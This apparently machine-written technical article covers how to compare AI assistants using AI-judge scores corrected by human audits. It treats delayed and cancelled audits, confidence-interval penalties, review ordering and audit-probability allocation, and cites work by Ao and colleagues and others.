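The saving is larger with correlated results because some requests are hard for every arm. If the arms handle different cases, one may look worse only because it got more of the hard ones. Testing them on the same cases removes much of that variation. At 40 labels a day, the saving in the second row would shorten a team's wait from about 11 days to 4. Both methods were given a list of three possible probability models that was guaranteed to include the true one, an important advantage that a company may lack.

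Ao and colleagues needed no such list when they tested four combinations of model and prompt on 385 real customer requests from BANKING77, a collection of banking queries with published labels. They ran every combination on every question, so each label scored all four. When they drew questions at random, they needed 222 labels on average to find a combination within one percentage point of the best. Drawing only from the 47 questions on which the combinations disagreed reduced that to 28 and cut the total cost by 82%.

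Both methods shared labels, so the saving came from skipping the other 338 questions. All four combinations had given the same answer to each of those, so they would all be right or all be wrong. Skipping them cannot bias the comparison, but the company learns which combination is most accurate without learning how accurate it is.

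## Choosing which waiting audits to review first

A company with more pending audits than its reviewers can finish this week has to decide which ones they read next. The order can change the date of the stopping decision, because only some of the pending audits affect the comparison that is delaying it. The order does not change how many audits the reviewers complete in a day.

### Ten arms and 400 pending audits

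In the March version of their paper, Ao and colleagues leave pending residuals out of the estimate and widen the interval to allow for them. For an arm with $N$ pulls and $P$ pending audits, the half-width becomes

$$w+\frac{P}{\pi_{\min}N},$$

where $w$ is the half-width without delay and $\pi_{\min}$ is the minimum audit probability. The added term is a penalty for the missing outcomes. A weighted residual is at most $1/\pi_{\min}$ in size, so one pending audit can move the estimate by at most $1/(\pi_{\min}N)$.

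Suppose a company is comparing ten assistants. Each has handled 10,000 conversations with a constant audit probability of 0.1, and each has 40 pending audits. The penalty for each assistant is $40/(0.1\times 10{,}000)=0.04$. The leader's estimate is 0.80 and the challenger's is 0.70, both with a half-width of 0.03 before the penalty. The other eight assistants are far below. The leader's lower bound, $0.80-0.07=0.73$, is below the challenger's upper bound, $0.70+0.07=0.77$, so the evaluation continues.

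Assume that the company makes no new pulls and that the returned residuals average zero, which leaves the estimates where they are. Each returned audit on the leader or the challenger then closes the overlap by 0.001. More than 40 of their 80 pending audits must come back. Reviewers complete 30 audits a day:

| End of day | Returned for these two arms, reviews spread evenly | Leader's lower bound minus challenger's upper bound | Returned for these two arms, reviewed first | Leader's lower bound minus challenger's upper bound |
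|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −0.034 | 30 | −0.010 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.028 | 60 | +0.020 (stop) |
| 6 | 36 | −0.004 | | |
| 7 | 42 | +0.002 (stop) | | |

Putting these two arms first brings the decision forward from day 7 to day 2 with the same reviewers.

The half-width of 0.03 is an assumption. With ten arms and $\delta=0.05$, the printed March formula gives about 0.49 for the residual part alone, and at that width no review order could separate the arms. The company would need an interval that adapts to the residuals it has observed. That interval would also have to account for the unknown size of the pending residuals, so returned audits would probably narrow it somewhat more than the table shows.

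The result depends less on the residuals averaging zero. When an audit on the leader returns with residual $R$, the estimate moves by $R/(\pi N)$ and the penalty falls by $1/(\pi N)$, where $\pi$ is the audit probability. The lower bound therefore rises by $(1+R)/(\pi N)$, which cannot be negative. Similarly, a returned audit on the challenger cannot raise its upper bound. If the leader's residuals averaged −0.1 and the challenger's +0.1, the company would need 45 audits instead of 41. It would stop on day 8 if it reviewed the arms evenly, and still on day 2 if it reviewed the leader and challenger first.

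When several challengers are close together, the leader's audits matter most because they help in its comparison with every challenger. Suppose five challengers stand at 0.70. If reviewers complete all 40 of the leader's audits and then one for each challenger, the evaluation can stop after 45 audits, on day 2. Spreading the reviews evenly over all six arms would delay the stop to day 5.

In their March conclusion, Ao and colleagues recommended that managers adjust review capacity or priorities when delays grow, especially for the leader and its closest challengers. They did not test this advice. Their experiments with late audits had only two arms, so every audit already belonged to the leader or the challenger. In November, they replaced the advice in their conclusion with a recommendation to choose review staffing and the rate of audit requests together. The queue simulation described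 earlier varied staffing, the request rate and the flow of cases. The argument for reviewing the leader and challenger first seems to rest on the arithmetic of the stopping rule.

### Some pending audits widen the interval more

The March penalty treats every pending audit as if the company had requested it with the minimum probability. Ao and colleagues need this only for a simpler formula. In their proof, each pending residual first appears with its own weight, and keeping those weights gives a smaller penalty that they do not state there:

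$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\ \text{pending}}\frac{1}{\pi_s}.$$

A pending audit that the company requested with probability $\pi_s$ widens the interval by up to $1/(\pi_s N)$. The company recorded $\pi_s$ when it requested the audit, so it can calculate this maximum before the result arrives.

If an arm has 10,000 pulls and 40 pending audits, 30 requested by the company with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.1, the March formula gives a penalty of 0.040 and the sum gives 0.016. Reviewing the ten rarely sampled cases first removes 0.010 from the sum, whereas reviewing ten of the others removes only 0.002. Reviewers should therefore start with the cases that had the lowest audit probability. If the probabilities are equal, they should start with whichever of the two arms has fewer pulls. If some reviews take much longer than others, reviewers should rank cases by the reduction per minute.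 A case with probability 0.1 that takes 20 minutes then ranks below one with probability 0.5 that takes two.

Using the proxy score can reduce the penalty further. An audited outcome lies between 0 and 1, so the residual of a case with proxy score $F$ lies between $-F$ and $1-F$. Only a negative residual can lower the leader's estimate, so a pending audit lowers the leader's lower bound by at most $F/(\pi_s N)$. It raises the challenger's upper bound by at most $(1-F)/(\pi_s N)$. If the pending cases in the ten-arm example have average scores of 0.80 for the leader and 0.70 for the challenger, the leader's lower bound starts at 0.738 and the challenger's upper bound at 0.742. The overlap is 0.004 instead of 0.04, and a few returned audits could end the evaluation on the first day.

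With this version, reviewers should start with the leader's highest-scoring conversations and the challenger's lowest-scoring ones. This is safe, even though it looks like cherry-picking in the leader's favour, because the interval still uses the worst case for every conversation that nobody has read.

The order in which audits need to be reviewed can depend on the kind of interval. In the queue simulation, each arm's interval used only the cases before its first pending audit, so reviewers would have to complete that audit before the interval could use any later case. By contrast, the penalty for one stuck audit in the ten-arm example is only 0.001.

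### Requesting audits where the judge is unreliable

Reviewers can take requested audits in any order, but the company still has to choose at random which audits to request and record each case's probability of being chosen. That probability stays the same no matter when a reviewer reads the case.

Ao and colleagues derive the best probabilities for a fixed average audit rate. Let $g$ be the mean squared residual for cases of a certain kind, such as long conversations with middling scores. Cases of this kind contribute $g/\pi$ to the variance of the estimate, and a small increase in $\pi$ reduces that contribution at a rate of $g/\pi^2$. The company gains most when this rate is the same for every kind of case, which requires

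$$\pi \propto \sqrt{g}.$$

The audit probability should therefore be proportional to the root-mean-square residual. For example, if the mean squared residual is 0.25 for an unreliable half of the cases and 0.05 for the other half, the unreliable half should have $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$ times the audit probability of the other half. With an average audit rate of 10%, the two rates are about 13.8% and 6.2%.

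Ao and colleagues simulated this case in March. Compared with auditing both halves equally, the rule cut the total cost by 21.2% when it was given the true variances, but by only 7.8% when it had to learn them from returned audits. The 21.2% is surprising because, by the formula, the best allocation lowers the variance of the correction by only about 13%. Most of their simulations averaged over 30 runs or fewer, so some of the difference may be chance.

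In the four-arm simulation described earlier, the same rule estimated the residual sizes as it ran and cut the average cost from 1,552 units under uniform auditing to 809. It saved 48% to 50% across the gaps tested. This judge's errors were unusually easy to locate because about three quarters of successful cases received a proxy score of exactly 1 and had no residual, so the rule could concentrate its audits on the others.

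The rule can also request too many audits. Ao and colleagues compared it with fixed audit rates in a live test with late audits and two language models whose accuracy differed by about 0.93. The costs below are calculated from their averages, at one unit per score and twenty per audit:

| Audit policy | Average pulls before stopping | Share audited | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 183 | 10.3% | 560 |
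| Fixed at 30% | 93 | 32.7% | 700 |
| In proportion to the residual | 97 | 39.7% | 870 |

The rule was the most expensive policy and stopped slightly later than the fixed 30% rate. The comparison is uneven because the rule audited more cases than either fixed rate.

The printed intervals cannot show the benefit of better allocation, because their width does not depend on where the audits go.

The kind of audit that the rule requests least often can be the kind to review first. The rule requests fewer audits where the judge is usually reliable, but each of those audits has a larger penalty while it is pending. In the example with two halves, a pending audit from the reliable half widens the interval by up to $16/N$, compared with $7/N$ for one from the unreliable half. Reviewers should therefore read the audit from the reliable half first, even though its residual is probably small, because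 the penalty allows for the largest possible residual.

### When bad results take longer to confirm

Suppose that a company requests 50 audits a day and that 20% of the cases are errors. An audit that finds an error takes 10 days, perhaps because a second reviewer has to agree, and any other audit takes 2 days. On day 20, the audits stand as follows:

| | Requested | Returned | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
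| Errors | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Other cases | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Share that are errors | 20% | 12% | 56% |

Averaging the returned audits gives an error rate of 12%. This is too low, because the average is only accurate if the pending cases resemble the returned ones, and more than half of the pending cases are errors. If requests continue at the same pace, the returned average rises to about 19% by day 100, but a company that stops early may already have made the wrong choice. A second assistant with an error rate of 15%, whose audits all return within two days, would look worse than this one even though it is better.

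Reviewing the easy cases first can create the same distortion, even if every case takes equally long to review. The queue orders recommended above would also distort a plain average, because they favour cases with particular scores.

The penalised interval remains valid because it allows for any outcome in the pending cases. On day 20, the company knows of 100 errors among 1,000 requested audits and does not know the outcome of 180. The share of errors among the requested audits must therefore lie between 10% and 28%, a range that contains the true 20%. The penalty allows for the pending residuals in the same way, and $w$ covers the random variation from sampling cases. Ao and colleagues prove that the interval holds for any pattern of delays, including delays that depend on the outcome. Only their bound on how much later the decision comes relies on the assumption that delay is unrelated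 to the outcome.

This protection makes the interval wide. With 10,000 pulls and an audit probability of 0.1, 180 pending audits add a penalty of 0.18. If the pace of pulls and the number of pending audits stay the same, the penalty falls to 0.036 by day 100.

A company that knows the longest possible delay can also safely use a plain average if it includes only audits old enough that they must all have returned. On day 20 these are the 500 from the first 10 days, of which 100, or 20%, found an error. The company leaves out the 320 more recent results that have already come back, because none of them found an error.

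### Cancelled audits

Cancelling the audits that have waited longest to reduce a backlog can make the distortion in the average permanent. In the example, all the audits that have waited more than two days are errors, so cancelling them would remove exactly the results that are missing from the average.

The proof for late audits also suggests that the company can safely handle a cancelled audit by counting it as permanently pending, because its residual is still missing and could be as large as before. Removing the audit from the pending count would narrow the interval as if a reviewer had found a residual of zero, which amounts to assuming that the AI judge was right about every case that nobody finished checking.

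Keeping the penalty does little harm when an arm is far below the leader. In the ten-arm example, the company could cancel all 320 audits on the eight such arms. Their intervals would stay 0.04 wider than necessary, but their upper bounds would still be well below the leader's lower bound. At 20 cents per audit, this would save $64 if the company pays on completion. Cancelling audits on the leader or challenger is more harmful, because only further pulls can then reduce the penalty. Doubling the pulls from 10,000 to 20,000 would halve the penalty.

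The company could also cancel pending audits at random. If it keeps each one with probability one half, regardless of how long the audit has waited, and doubles the weight of those it keeps, the estimate remains unbiased, but the interval must allow for the larger weights. Once the evaluation has stopped and the company has announced a winner, cancelling the remaining audits cannot affect the guarantee on that announcement.

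### Doubtful cases or a random sample

Sending reviewers the most doubtful cases is sensible when the goal is to correct individual judgments. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, propose a method of this kind for an AI judge that picks the better of two answers. It starts with a few comparisons that people have checked and estimates, for every other comparison, the probability that a person would agree with the judge. Each round has three steps:

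1. A model updates these probabilities, using similar comparisons and those where the judge's choice is already well supported.
2. The method selects comparisons for human review, giving priority to those that are uncertain or likely to influence the estimates for others.
3. Returned labels become fixed points for the next round. Comparisons still awaiting a label go into a waiting pool, so that the method does not request them again.

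The waiting pool prevents duplicate requests, but it does not correct for the bias that missing labels can cause. If people take longer to confirm that the judge was wrong, the model will at first learn mostly from cases where the judge was right and may overestimate the judge's accuracy.

Labels chosen this way also over-represent hard cases, so a company could not use them to compare arms unless it knew each comparison's probability of being audited. It could add a small random chance of review for every comparison and record all the probabilities, but this would use some review time on cases where the judge is almost certainly right.

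Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, build their protocol around such random audits. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and an AI judge that marks each attempt as a success or failure. Evaluators often measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's score. This can fail if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on long attempts and some agents take more steps than others. In a partly simulated test with four agents, this correction left average errors of up to 0.245 in an agent's success rate and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. With random audits, the average error stayed below 0.003 for every agent.

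In this protocol, the evaluator first audits a pilot sample chosen with known probabilities. She uses the results to estimate the standard deviation of outcomes among attempts with the same features and verdict. She then selects attempts for a second sample, each with a probability proportional to this standard deviation and never below a fixed minimum. Ao and colleagues use a similar rule, but theirs is based on the size of the judge's residual instead of the variation left after a fitted prediction.

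Targeting audits gained little in the study by Ameur and colleagues. Auditing at a uniform rate gave a variance 7.7% above the best achievable. Learning the audit probabilities from a pilot barely helped with 20,000 attempts, leaving the variance 7.6% above the best, and the excess fell to 1.8% only with 500,000 attempts. Choosing audits at random with known probabilities removed the bias, while targeting mainly improved precision.

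Ameur and colleagues also provide a confidence sequence for evaluators who check results repeatedly, which allows the audit probabilities to change during the test. They simulated 200 evaluations and checked the results after each of 3,000 attempts. The confidence sequence contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of the evaluations, while ordinary confidence intervals did so in 53.5%.

Their confidence sequence has no term for a pending label, because it updates after every attempt, using the audit result if there is one. An evaluator with late audits could process the attempts in order and pause at the first one whose label is missing. The guarantee would still hold, but a single late audit would delay all the results behind it, so reviewers would have to complete each agent's oldest pending audit first.
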